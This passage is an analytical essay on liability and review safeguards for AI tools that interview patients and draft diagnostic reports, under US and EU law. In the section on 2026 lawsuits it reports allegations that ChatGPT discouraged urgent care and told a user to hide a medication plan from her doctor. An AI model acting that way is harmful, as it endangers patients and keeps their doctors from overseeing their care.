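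A fall in physicians' detection rate can cancel out an improvement in the software. If the maker halves the error rate to 5 per 1,000 reports and the detection rate falls from 70% to 40%, 3 signed reports per 1,000 will contain an error, the same as before. Patients would be no safer, although the maker could truthfully advertise half as many errors.

Physicians can also be much worse at catching some types of error than their average detection rate suggests. Suppose the 10 errors are 5 inventions and 5 omissions, and the physician catches 90% of the inventions but only 50% of the omissions. The average is still 70%, but omissions make up five-sixths of the errors that remain. Physicians can also introduce errors. If they add a serious error to 1 in 500 good drafts, the number of faulty reports per 1,000 rises from 3 to 5.

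### Designing the review for Version B

The wrong-advice experiments suggest that Version B should not show its diagnosis first. It could show the physician only the history, as Version C does, until they have examined the man and entered their own diagnosis. Urgent warnings would still have to appear immediately so that his treatment is not delayed. Withholding the diagnosis seems a sensible precaution, but the experiments did not test whether the order makes a difference. Busy physicians might also type the first diagnosis that comes to mind just to open the draft.

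The maker should keep the full transcript and link each statement in the draft to the patient's own words. These links would expose errors like the false sentence about the navel and help the maker meet the FDA's criterion of independent review. Because links cannot reveal omissions, the software should also highlight facts in the transcript that the draft leaves out and list important questions the software didn't ask.

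The physicians Vedadi and colleagues interviewed wanted access to the transcript, and the review screen included it. But the trial did not compare review with and without a transcript, so the benefit of having one remains unmeasured. Clinicians also need a chance to read it, and some in AMIE's Boston study had no chance to read the transcript or summary.

Guardrailed AMIE's confirmation step would suit Version B well, because only the patient knows whether "stomach" meant his navel or his lower right side. He should confirm the facts in the draft before the physician sees them, without seeing the diagnosis. The trial did not test this step separately, and a tired patient may approve a wrong summary, so the physician should still ask again about the few most important facts.

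There is little evidence on how long a review should take. The specialists in the PreA trial spent about 15 seconds on each report, while guardrailed AMIE's reviewers needed about 60% of the time that a full consultation by text takes. The PreA specialists were about to see the patient, as Version B's physician would be, so they did not need to resolve everything from the report. A clinic that expects its physicians to check every statement cannot plan on 15 seconds per report. It should time careful reviews in a pilot before deciding how many patients to book.

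A second AI model could help with some of the checking. Fox and colleagues cite research in which an AI checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in hospital summaries. Such checkers have more trouble finding omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested five kinds of remedy, including different instructions and repeated votes, and none made the checkers reliable enough at finding omissions in a single note. The maker can use a checker to flag unsupported statements, but a draft without flags may still be incomplete.

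The Auditor General of Ontario recommends that scribe software make users confirm that they have reviewed each note. A confirmation button costs little to add and reminds the physician to check, but it doesn't show how carefully they read the note. The physician may be liable for a signed report even after a careless review, so the clinic also needs to know whether reviews are catching errors.

In Taylor and colleagues' study, physicians left 14.9% of 960 notes unedited, and the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another. The researchers recommend monitoring how much physicians edit, because a change could reveal that they are becoming less careful. The number of changed words is a crude measure, though. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* points out that automated comparisons usually do not show what content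 changed. Version B should therefore save both the draft and the edited report, and label changes to the history, diagnosis and urgency separately.

Planted errors are a more direct test. The clinic could mix drafts containing them, written about invented patients, into the physicians' work and count how many errors the physicians correct, as airport security services do with images of weapons. The invented cases would have to be kept out of real patients' records. If the physicians caught 70 of 100 planted errors, their true detection rate would probably be between 60% and 78%. If there were one serious error per 100 drafts, about 2 to 4 errors would then remain in every 1,000 signed reports, provided the planted errors were as hard to find as the real ones.

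## Liability in the United States

A physician who reviews Version B's drafts will still sign a few with serious errors, and nobody reviews Version A's reports before the patient acts on them. Suppose the man with the moving pain gets a report that diagnoses a stomach bug. He stays home for two days, his appendix bursts, and he needs emergency surgery and ten days in hospital. Who has to compensate him depends mostly on state law, much of which judges have developed case by case.

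With Version B, he could sue the physician, the hospital or clinic, and the developer. If he bought Version A directly from its developer, he could sue only the developer.

### Whether the delay caused the harm

Whoever he sues, he normally has to show that the mistake more likely than not caused his injury. Suppose that 45 of every 100 men like him have a burst appendix after a two-day delay, and 15 would have one even with surgery on the first night. If a burst appendix is the only injury that counts, the probability that the delay caused his is

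(45 − 15) / 45 = 67%

He would probably win on this point. If 25 of the 100 would have had a burst appendix anyway, the figure falls to 44%, and under the ordinary rule he gets nothing, even if the mistake was obvious.

Some states compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery, even if they probably would not have recovered anyway. The highest court in Massachusetts accepted such a claim in 2008, in the case of a patient whose doctor missed his stomach cancer. Texas rejects these claims. The Massachusetts ruling was limited to medical malpractice, so it may not help patients who sue a software company.

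With Version A, the patient also has to show what he would have done without the report. If he would have gone to bed anyway, the report did not change what he did. His chat may settle this, for example if he typed "should I go to the hospital tonight?" before the tool reassured him.

### The physician who signs the report

To win a malpractice claim over Version B, the man must prove that the physician fell below the standard of care. He usually needs another physician to testify about what a competent colleague would have done. With a 29-year-old who has had a day of pain and vomiting, a competent physician would press on his belly and tell him when to come back, and might order a blood test or a scan.

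A physician who signs the report adopts its diagnosis and can't defend an error just by pointing out that the software suggested it. But missing appendicitis is not automatically negligent, because the condition is hard to recognise early. A physician who examined the patient properly, found nothing and warned him to return if the pain moved may have met the standard of care.

The false sentence about the navel is a harder case. If the draft stated that the pain had not moved, the experts would argue about whether a competent physician would have read the transcript or asked the patient again, because there is no settled practice yet. A clinic rule requiring physicians to read every transcript would help the patient's case if the physician had not read this one.

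The physician can also face liability for overriding good advice. Suppose the draft named appendicitis and the physician changed it to a stomach bug. The patient's lawyers could show the jury both versions and the time of the edit. This would look bad to the jury, but it would not prove negligence, since most people the hypothetical tool flags for appendicitis don't have it.

### How mock jurors judge physicians who use AI

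Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment led by Michael Bernstein and published in *NEJM AI*. The researchers asked 1,334 US adults to read about a patient suing a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. They randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether participants learned how often the AI was wrong. Participants then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

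| What participants read about the AI | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI also missed it, with its error rate | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it, with its error rate | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every row. Compared with using no AI, overruling a correct AI raised the share who sided with the patient by about 17 percentage points for the brain bleed and 14 for the cancer. When the AI had also missed the abnormality, its error helped the radiologist little or not at all, and the small differences from the first row could easily be chance. AI therefore seemed to add more risk than protection for a physician worried only about lawsuits.

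AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* also reports that error rates helped the radiologist, though much less for lung cancer. This suggests that Version B's maker should give physicians exact figures. In the invented example, 81% of the tool's appendicitis warnings are false alarms, which would help a physician who overrode a correct warning. Only 5 of the 765 people it clears (0.7%) have appendicitis, which would help a physician who trusted the tool when it wrongly cleared a patient.

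An earlier experiment by Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer, published in 2021, also varied the treatment. They gave 2,000 US adults a case in which an AI system recommended either standard or unusual care, and the physician accepted or rejected the advice. Participants judged a physician who accepted advice to give standard care less liable than one who rejected it, but rejecting advice to give unusual care offered no similar protection. If an AI-drafted report recommends a routine examination for appendicitis, the physician therefore has a strong legal reason to do it.

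Bernstein's group has since tested whether jurors judge a radiologist differently for reading a scan before seeing the AI's result. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes the follow-up, in which nearly 300 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged on a CT scan, leaving the patient with irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without AI and then again with it. Nearly 75% of jurors thought the radiologist who read the scan once had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% for the one who read it twice. If the groups were about equal in size, the true difference could be anywhere from about 11 to 33 points.

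This gives Version B's maker another reason to withhold the diagnosis until the physician has examined the man and entered their own. But a second look could bring the legal benefit without improving the diagnosis. The radiologist who read the scan twice still missed the bleed, and a busy clinic could adopt the same routine mainly because it looks diligent.

The follow-up also doesn't cover the man's main scenario, in which the draft is wrong. AJMC (2026) says it is unknown whether a double reading reduces liability when the AI misses the abnormality, and that the study cannot predict real outcomes. Real jurors hear experts from both sides and argue with each other, and many claims settle before reaching a jury. Bernstein told Penn State that people's views of AI are changing quickly along with the technology. The direction of these results is probably more reliable than the percentages.

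### The hospital or clinic

A hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence, so if it employs the physician who signed the tool's draft report, the patient can sue both. Many American physicians work in hospitals as independent contractors, but the hospital may still be liable for their negligence if patients reasonably believe these physicians are its employees.

He could also argue that the hospital itself was careless. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), Pennsylvania's highest court listed four duties a hospital owes directly to patients: keeping its facilities and equipment safe, choosing competent physicians, overseeing the people who practise there, and adopting and enforcing adequate rules. Not every state accepts this list, but three of the duties fit Version B fairly well. The hospital may have bought the tool without checking the evidence for it, left physicians only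 30 seconds for each draft, or had no procedure for reporting errors.

The man has to show that the hospital's failure caused his injury. If the hospital never tested the tool on older patients, that was careless, but it wouldn't help his case because he is 29. His case would be much stronger if six physicians had already complained that drafts got the location of pain wrong and the hospital had done nothing.

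A clinic has a reason not to test its physicians with planted errors, because the results could be used against it in court. A finding that they catch only 30% of the errors would be damaging if the clinic then changed nothing. State peer-review laws and the federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 can keep some safety records out of court, so the clinic should ask a lawyer how to set up the test before it starts. Not testing is hardly safer, because a patient's lawyers could call that negligent too.

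Most courts treat hospitals as providers of services rather than sellers of the products they use, so the patient would have to prove that the hospital was careless, not just that the software was defective. If the hospital offered Version A on its website as the first step for patients with pain, it could be liable for choosing the tool even though no physician took part.

### Whether the software is a product

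The man can sue the developer for negligence, product liability or both. Product liability has advantages for him, because the court examines the product more than the company's conduct, and in some cases he needn't prove carelessness. But he first has to convince the court that the software is a product. American courts traditionally applied product liability law to physical goods, and often treated software as a service and the information in it as ideas.

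In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on an encyclopaedia to identify them, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeal court held that the ideas in the book were not a product. It contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, and suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product. Version A seems closer to the charts because it takes one person's data and returns a result for that person to act on.

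*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the best-known ruling on chatbots. Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had talked at length with characters on its app, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The judge also let Garcia pursue Google as the alleged supplier of a component, which matters to companies that supply foundation models. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no appeal ruling, and other courts can rule differently.

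The man's lawyers would therefore complain that Version A's design lets an interview about belly pain end without asking whether the pain has moved, which sounds like a design defect. Complaining that it told him stomach bugs pass in three days would sound more like an objection to ideas. The distinction is rather artificial for an interview tool, because the tool is designed to produce such statements.

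Online companies also rely on Section 230, a federal law that protects them from liability for content that other people provide. In July 2025 a New York appeal court used it to dismiss claims that social media algorithms had helped radicalise a mass shooter. The court held that the law would protect the platforms even if they were products. Version A's maker would have trouble using this defence, because its own software writes the report.

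### Design defects and warnings

Most states judge a design partly by whether a reasonable alternative would have prevented the harm without unacceptable drawbacks. Version A's maker could have set the tool to raise the alarm more readily. Suppose that, among 1,000 users, this setting would have caught 48 of the 50 people with appendicitis instead of 45, but raised 285 false alarms instead of 190. There would be about 32 more unnecessary trips to hospital for each additional person caught.

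If each trip costs $1,000 and each missed case causes $50,000 of harm, the change costs $95,000 and prevents $150,000 of harm, so the original setting looks defective. At $2,000 a trip, the change costs $190,000, which is more than the harm it prevents, so the original setting looks reasonable. Jurors seldom do this calculation explicitly, but the experts for both sides would argue over its inputs. The man would have much better evidence if he could point to an alternative that catches more cases with few extra false alarms, such as a required question about where the pain began.

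A maker might defend itself by showing that its tool performs as well as a median clinician, one of the comparisons the FDA has suggested. Digital Health Insights notes that it is unclear how that approach would fit with liability for harm. Such evidence would probably impress a jury, but it would not completely answer the design claim, because a tool can match the median clinician and still lack a cheap safeguard.

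The man could also argue that the false report is a manufacturing defect. A maker is strictly liable for a product that departs from its intended design, such as a cracked bottle, no matter how carefully it was made. If 19 of 20 identical interviews would have sent him to hospital and his did not, his report looks rather like the cracked bottle. The maker would reply that every patient gets the same software and that variable output is part of the design. This argument is risky for the man because courts have usually treated software errors as design problems.

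His other main claim is failure to warn. Under the learned intermediary rule, the maker of a prescription drug or device generally meets its duty by adequately warning the physician, who can then decide what the patient needs to know. Version B's maker could rely on this rule if it clearly warned physicians that drafts can misstate where the pain is and told them to check the transcript. If the physician ignored an adequate warning, the claim against the maker would probably fail. The rule does not excuse a bad design, and it may not cover what the tool tells the patient directly during the interview.

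Version A has no physician to warn, so the reason for the rule does not apply. Its maker has to warn the man directly, in words he can understand and will probably notice. An adequate warning might be, "This tool can miss appendicitis. Go to hospital if the pain moves to your lower right side." A general notice that AI can make mistakes does not help him decide what to do.

### When federal approval blocks a claim

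The federal device statute blocks state requirements that differ from federal ones, an effect called preemption. The statute can also block lawsuits, because a jury verdict awarding damages under state law can count as a state requirement.

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery during a heart procedure. The FDA had given the catheter premarket approval after examining its design, manufacturing and labelling in detail. The Supreme Court ruled 8 to 1 that Riegel's claims of negligence and defective design could not proceed, because they would have required a different catheter from the one the FDA had approved.

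In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed claims over a pacemaker that had reached the market through 510(k) clearance. The FDA had reviewed whether the pacemaker was equivalent to an older one, not whether its design was safe, so a verdict against Medtronic would not conflict with any specific federal requirement.

| FDA status | Likely effect on the man's claims against the developer |
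|---|---|
| No authorisation, as with a general chatbot | No approval blocks them |
| 510(k) clearance | Usually no effect |
| De Novo classification | Probably little effect, unless a claim conflicts with a special control |
| Premarket approval | Blocks most of them, except claims that the developer broke federal requirements |

The De Novo row is the least certain, and De Novo is the route Version A's maker would want. In *Papike v. Tambrands* (1997), a federal appeals court held that the FDA's detailed rules on tampon warnings blocked a claim that the warning should have included more information. If the FDA prescribed the exact warning for interview tools, the same reasoning could defeat the man's complaint about the warning's wording. It would not defeat a claim that the tool should have asked about the pain, unless another control covered that question.

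If the FDA kept Version A in Class III and approved it, he could be left with nobody to sue, because there is no physician and *Riegel* would block most claims against the developer. He could still win by proving that the developer broke a federal requirement that matches a duty under state law, for example by installing an update outside its approved change plan. Blocking other claims makes some sense if the FDA has examined the risk of missed appendicitis thoroughly, but much less if it accepted an uncertain estimate and left the rest to monitoring.

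In 2019, when the FDA first proposed letting AI devices change after review, product liability lawyer David Ferrera told Bloomberg Law that it was unclear whether the rules would be "rigorous enough to support preemption". That doubt applies even more to a generative tool whose full performance becomes known only after sale. Even if preemption protected the device's maker, the man could still sue a physician who misused an approved device.

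### The 2026 lawsuits over ChatGPT's advice

Patients and families have begun to sue OpenAI. Scott Winters, from Florida, sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on July 22, 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking urgent care for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, according to The News International's *OpenAI sued after ChatGPT's health advice led to medical emergency, lawsuit claims* (2026). He also accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence and failing to protect people who ask about their health, as CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports.

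The parents of a 31-year-old software engineer from Seattle filed a wrongful death suit in the autumn, according to *ChatGPT Medical Advice Death* (Laguerre, 2026). They say that their daughter died after following ChatGPT's plan for stopping her epilepsy medication. They also allege that the chatbot told her to hide the plan from her doctor and continue it even when she had seizures, according to *Don't Tell the Doctor* (Guetta, 2026), an article on the Israeli news site ynet. OpenAI replied that newer versions are better at recognising situations that need urgent attention.

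In a third suit, the plaintiff claims that ChatGPT's advice on mental health treatment broke California law (CBS News, *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*).

These are allegations, and OpenAI can contest the facts and the law. It could argue that ChatGPT is a general service, that its terms told users not to rely on it for medical decisions, or that something else caused the harm. In many states, a jury can reduce an award if the user was partly at fault. OpenAI's statement about newer versions does little to resolve the case. Courts often refuse to treat a later improvement as proof that the earlier product was defective, though plaintiffs can sometimes use it to show that a safer design was possible.

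Winters's case is closest to the abdominal pain example because both involve reassurance that delayed urgent care. The man in that example would have a simpler case against Version A's maker. The company sells the tool to tell people what is probably wrong with them, so it could hardly argue that he should not have used it for that.

Showing that an AI tool practised medicine without a licence may do little to prove negligence. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), New York's highest court held that a chiropractor's lack of a medical licence did not prove that he had treated his patient carelessly. The state later passed a law that makes unlicensed practice prima facie evidence of negligence in such cases. Where no similar law exists, a plaintiff would still have to show what was wrong with the tool's advice.

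### Contracts and insurance

Even when a jury assigns fault, a contract often determines who pays. Suppose the jury awards the man $500,000 for an error in Version B and assigns 40% of the fault to the clinic's physician and 60% to the developer. Without a contract, the clinic would owe $200,000 and the developer $300,000.

The developer's standard terms may require the clinic to indemnify the developer (cover its losses) for any claim that arises from clinical use. The clinic would then pay the whole $500,000, although the jury mostly blamed the software.

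A clinic with more bargaining power might get the developer to indemnify it instead, but with a cap equal to one year's fees, say $50,000. In some states the man can collect the full award from either defendant. If he collects it from the clinic, the clinic could recover only $50,000 of the developer's $300,000 share and would bear the remaining $450,000 of the award.

In October 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) addressed these terms in a new framework that targets vendors' indemnification clauses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). The AMA has an obvious interest in the issue because it represents physicians, but patients have an interest too. A developer that has passed on the cost of its errors has less reason to prevent them, and a small clinic that takes on that cost cannot fix the model.

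A contract between the clinic and the developer does not reduce what the man can claim, but his own agreement to Version A's terms might. Those terms could include a waiver of liability or require him to go to private arbitration instead of court. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), California's highest court refused to enforce a waiver that a hospital required a patient to sign on admission, because patients who need care are in no position to bargain. A court might extend that reasoning to diagnostic software. Arbitration clauses are harder to avoid if he clearly agreed to them.

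Whether a successful claimant gets paid can depend on insurance. The physician's malpractice policy will probably cover a signed diagnosis even if software drafted it, but the clinic should check for conditions on using AI. The developer's cover may have a bigger gap. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. A start-up with such an exclusion, no separate cover and little cash could lose in court and pay the patient almost nothing. Clinics should ask to see the developer's policy and not rely on a certificate that it has "liability insurance".

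State limits on damages can also affect whom a patient sues. California caps compensation for pain and suffering in malpractice cases, and in 2026 the cap is $470,000 for injuries that do not cause death. The cap protects health care providers but not ordinary product makers, so a severely injured patient may prefer to sue the developer.

### Digital Diagnostics' acceptance of liability

Digital Diagnostics, which makes the autonomous eye software IDx-DR, has chosen to accept liability for its product's diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance for them. A primary care doctor who uses the software as instructed is therefore not responsible for its reading of an image that the doctor isn't trained to interpret. The doctor remains responsible for acting on the result, for example by referring the patient to an eye specialist. The American Medical Association has taken the same position in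 its policy on autonomous AI since 2019.

This is fair, and it also helps sales, because few doctors would want to be responsible for a machine's judgement about a retina. But the company's risk is fairly predictable, because its software screens for only one disease, its trial measured how often the software misses that disease, and the damage usually develops slowly enough for a later examination to find it.

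Version A's maker would have a much harder promise to keep. The invented tool misses 5 cases of appendicitis per 1,000 interviews. If 1 in 10 of those misses led to a $300,000 payment, the expected cost would be $150,000 per 1,000 interviews, or $150 each. If 1 in 100 did, it would be $15 each. Doctronic charges $4 for a prescription renewal in Utah, so even $15 could make a cheap interview impossible.

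The maker could reduce its liability costs by having the tool send more people to hospital. Someone sent to the emergency department with a stomach bug seldom sues, but someone whose appendix bursts after the tool missed appendicitis may. Liability therefore gives makers a reason to accept more false alarms. That is safer than a tool that reassures everyone, but patients and insurers would pay for much of the extra care.

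### Who should be accountable

On October 19, 2026, the American Hospital Association recommended that the FDA hold technology companies responsible for medical devices that use generative AI (*AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices*, 2026).

In an earlier consultation, hospitals told the FDA that manufacturers should be responsible for monitoring AI devices, MedTech Dive reported. In its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices*, the American Hospital Association asked for vendor and developer evaluation standards that reflect the risk of each device.

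Their best argument is that the developer knows how it tested the model, what changed in the last update and which errors other customers have reported, while a rural clinic with four doctors knows none of this unless the developer tells it. If Version B has started to misstate where the pain is in one draft out of 200, the developer can notice the pattern across all its customers long before the clinic does.

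Developers can fairly reply that they don't control how clinics use the tool. Version B's maker cannot examine the man, decide how many patients a physician sees in an hour or make the physician read the transcript. If the developer had to pay for every wrong report, a clinic could save money by rushing its reviews at the developer's expense. The developer might then withdraw from small clinics, which are hard to supervise, or charge them more.

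Pennic reports that ATA Action, a telehealth lobby that wants manufacturers to be accountable, urged the FDA to compare AI with the care patients would realistically get, which in some places means a six-month wait or no care at all. Developers can also use this argument. It is a strong argument about whether to allow a tool but a weaker defence in court, because a developer that carelessly misleads one patient cannot offset that harm with the benefits to others. It helps the developer only if the patient would not have received care any earlier without the tool.

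*AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the AMA's framework gives physicians, developers and health care organisations distinct responsibilities. This is more balanced than the slogan that developers, not doctors, should answer for AI, and it is more defensible provided that each party answers for what it can control. For Version B, the developer would answer for the false sentence and for known errors it did not disclose, the clinic for the time it allowed, and the physician for the examination. More than one of them may be at fault for the same burst appendix. For Version A, the developer controls nearly everything and should bear nearly all of the liability.

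The FDA can influence liability only indirectly. In 2024 its advisers debated whether accountability was within the agency's remit, and some pointed out that the FDA does not regulate the practice of medicine, RAPS reported. The agency can require developers to disclose error rates and monitor their tools, which would give an injured patient better evidence, but changing who pays the patient is up to courts and legislatures.

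### Federal and state bills

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and argue that others were at fault, so the law does not make every developer liable for every error.

New York bill S7263, as introduced in 2025, would let people sue the owner of a chatbot that gives advice only a licensed professional may give. Telling users that they are talking to a machine would not be a defence. The bill would help the man in a lawsuit against Version A's maker, but it might also lead owners of general chatbots to make them refuse medical questions.

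Two federal bills from 2025 take nearly opposite approaches to liability. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would define AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue developers for defective design or inadequate warnings. It would also restrict contract terms that waive developers' liability. The bill would settle the question left open after *Garcia* and reduce the risk to clinics from one-sided contracts.

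Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead protect developers from civil claims over errors when a physician or other learned professional uses the AI to serve a client. The protection would not cover recklessness, and to receive it developers would have to publish information about how their models work, how they perform and where they fail. Version B's maker could qualify, and the man would then have to recover damages from the physician and the clinic, which the provider groups are trying to prevent. Version A's maker could not qualify, because its user is a patient.

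The disclosure in the RISE Act is useful, since a physician needs error rates to decide how far to trust a draft. But full protection from liability seems too much to give developers in return. A physician who knows that 1 draft in 100 contains a serious error still does not know which one, and the developer would lose much of its financial incentive to reduce the error rate. Both bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

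## Liability in the European Union and the United Kingdom

If the man whose appendix burst lives in Germany, he may be able to claim compensation from Version A's maker without proving that the maker was careless. The EU has had no-fault liability for defective products since 1985, but lawyers disagreed about whether it covered software. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, settles the question for new products by explicitly covering software.

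Directive (EU) 2024/2853 originally applied to products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026", while the old rules covered those placed on the market before that date. A product placed on the market on 9 December would have fallen under neither. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) fixed this by changing the wording to "after 8 December 2026".

### Software and information

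Under the directive, software is a product whether the man installs it on his phone or uses it on a website, and whether or not he pays. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers create and supply it outside any business. If Version A's maker builds an exempt model into its tool, the maker is liable for the model's defects, but the model's developers are not.

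Information, such as the content of an e-book, is not a product. The EU's Court of Justice had already reached a similar conclusion in 2021, in a case about an Austrian newspaper column on treating pain with grated horseradish. The column told readers to leave the horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a bad skin reaction, but the court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

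Version A's maker could argue that "you probably have a stomach bug" is also just wrong information, but this argument seems weak. A person wrote the column for all readers, while Version A produced its report by processing this man's answers, and the directive is meant to cover harm that software causes "through its execution". If generated text were exempt as information, the directive would cover little of what language models do, even though it names AI systems as products.

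### Whether a wrong sentence is a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how the maker presents the product, who uses it and how people will foreseeably use it, including some misuse. A patient in pain could surely be expected to write "stomach" when he means his lower right side. A warning cannot make an otherwise unsafe product safe, so a notice that the tool may miss appendicitis would not by itself protect the maker.

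The directive has no special rule for a single wrong sentence. People can reasonably expect software to repeat correctly what they have just told it, so the false sentence about the navel looks like a defect. A company that sells diagnoses would find it awkward to argue in its defence that everyone knows language models sometimes make things up. According to the directive's recitals (its explanatory introduction), a manufacturer also remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm.

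A tool that recorded every fact correctly but still ranked a stomach bug first is harder to call defective. Doctors miss early appendicitis too, and nobody is entitled to a tool that is always right. A court would probably look at how often the tool misses appendicitis, what the maker promised, and whether an obvious extra question would have prevented the error. If the maker advertised that the tool was "as good as your doctor", the public could expect a higher level of safety.

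Courts must also consider whether a product designed to prevent harm, such as a smoke alarm, failed to do so. Version A is partly such a product, since its most important task is to send the right people to hospital. Unlike a smoke alarm, however, it can also tell people that they are safe to stay at home.

In 2015 the Court of Justice ruled that if a series of pacemakers has a potential defect, each pacemaker in it can count as defective without being tested individually. The new directive keeps this principle. Every user of a given release of Version A runs the same software, so if a court found that release defective because the software never asked whether pain had moved, the next patient's claim would be much easier.

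### Who can be sued, and for what harm

The man can sue several companies and recover the full amount from any of them that is liable.

| Possible defendant | When it is liable |
|---|---|
| Version A's maker | The tool is defective |
| The foundation model's supplier | The model is defective and made the tool defective |
| The importer or the maker's authorised representative in the EU | The maker is based outside the EU |
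| A distributor | It fails, within a month of his request, to name its own supplier or a company in the EU that he can sue |
| Anyone who substantially modifies the tool without the maker's agreement and then supplies it or puts it into use | The modified tool is defective |

The model's supplier can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the design of Version A, for example if the maker had instructed the model to keep interviews under ten questions. A hospital that adapted Version B for children without the maker's agreement would change the tool's purpose and risks, and could become liable as a manufacturer (last row of the table).

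The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health. If Version A wrongly told a woman that she probably had bowel cancer, she could claim for an anxiety disorder diagnosed by a doctor, but not for a few sleepless nights. National law determines how much she gets and whether she can claim for pain and suffering. Discrimination, loss of privacy and purely financial loss do not by themselves support a claim under the directive. A man who lost a day's wages because of a false alarm, but suffered no injury, would need another legal basis.

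In much of Europe, a public health insurer will have paid for the man's surgery, and the directive lets an insurer that has taken over his rights sue in his place. Such a claim may worry Version A's maker more than one from a single patient, because an insurer can search its records for other people whose appendix burst after they used the tool.

### Updates and learning after sale

Manufacturers can usually defend themselves by showing that a defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. They cannot use this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within their control. A manufacturer has control for as long as it can supply updates. If an update in March makes Version A miss more cases of appendicitis, the manufacturer is liable even if the tool was safe in January.

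This probably also applies when the foundation model's supplier changes the model without notice. The maker chose to connect its tool to that model, and the directive treats components the maker has authorised as within its control. The maker may be able to recover its money from the supplier, which is another reason to negotiate a fixed version of the model and advance notice of changes.

A large enough update, or continued learning by the AI, can count as a substantial modification. The law then treats the modified AI as a new product.

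### Getting the evidence

The man starts with his chat with the tool and his hospital records. Once these make his claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. He would want the full log of his interview, the maker's test results, complaints about similar errors, and the dates of recent updates. He would also want any document explaining why the maker did not set the tool to raise the alarm more readily.

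The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who sees a document. It can also require the maker to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters because most lawyers could do little with a language model's raw logs. The maker can ask for evidence too, such as messages the man sent a friend that night saying he hated hospitals and would not go.

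EU countries are implementing disclosure rules differently. According to Inside Privacy, Covington's blog on data law, Denmark's draft lets courts order a company to compile new documents from existing information, while Finland's only lets them decide how the company presents existing evidence. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns companies that advice from their in-house lawyers is not confidential in many EU countries.

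### When the court presumes a defect or a cause

The man normally has to prove the defect, his injury and the causal link between them. The directive makes this easier through several presumptions, all of which the maker can try to rebut.

| What the court presumes | What the man must show | Example with Version A |
|---|---|---|
| A defect | The maker failed to disclose evidence as required | It will not hand over the interview log |
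| A defect | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The maker knew that the tool misplaced pain and did nothing to reduce the risk |
| A defect | An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm | The report contradicts what he typed, and he stayed at home because of it |
| A causal link | The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect | His appendix burst after the tool failed to recognise appendicitis |
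| A defect, a causal link or both | Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and the defect or link is likely | Nobody can say why the model ranked a stomach bug first |

The last presumption suits AI particularly well. The recitals mention innovative medical devices and machine learning as factors that can make proof too difficult. The man would not have to explain how the model works.

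A presumption of causation could make a large difference. In the earlier example, there was a 67% probability that the delay caused the patient's burst appendix, which is enough under the ordinary American standard of proof. German courts normally require something close to certainty, so 67% might not be enough there without a presumption.

In the other version of that example, the probability was only 44%, and it is unclear whether a court would call that "likely". But if the court applied the presumption for typical harm instead, the maker would have to show that this man's appendix would have burst anyway, and the 56% chance of that is far from certain. A patient who would recover nothing in most American courts might therefore win in Germany, although nobody knows yet how judges will apply these rules.

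Businesses are worried about this uncertainty. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU’s New Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the Commission for guidance on the presumptions. Reed Smith adds that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", and that courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this. Guidance would be useful, especially on what "likely" means. The presumptions seem reasonable for a tool like Version A, because the maker has the logs and test results and the patient has almost no evidence.

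### How breaches of safety law help

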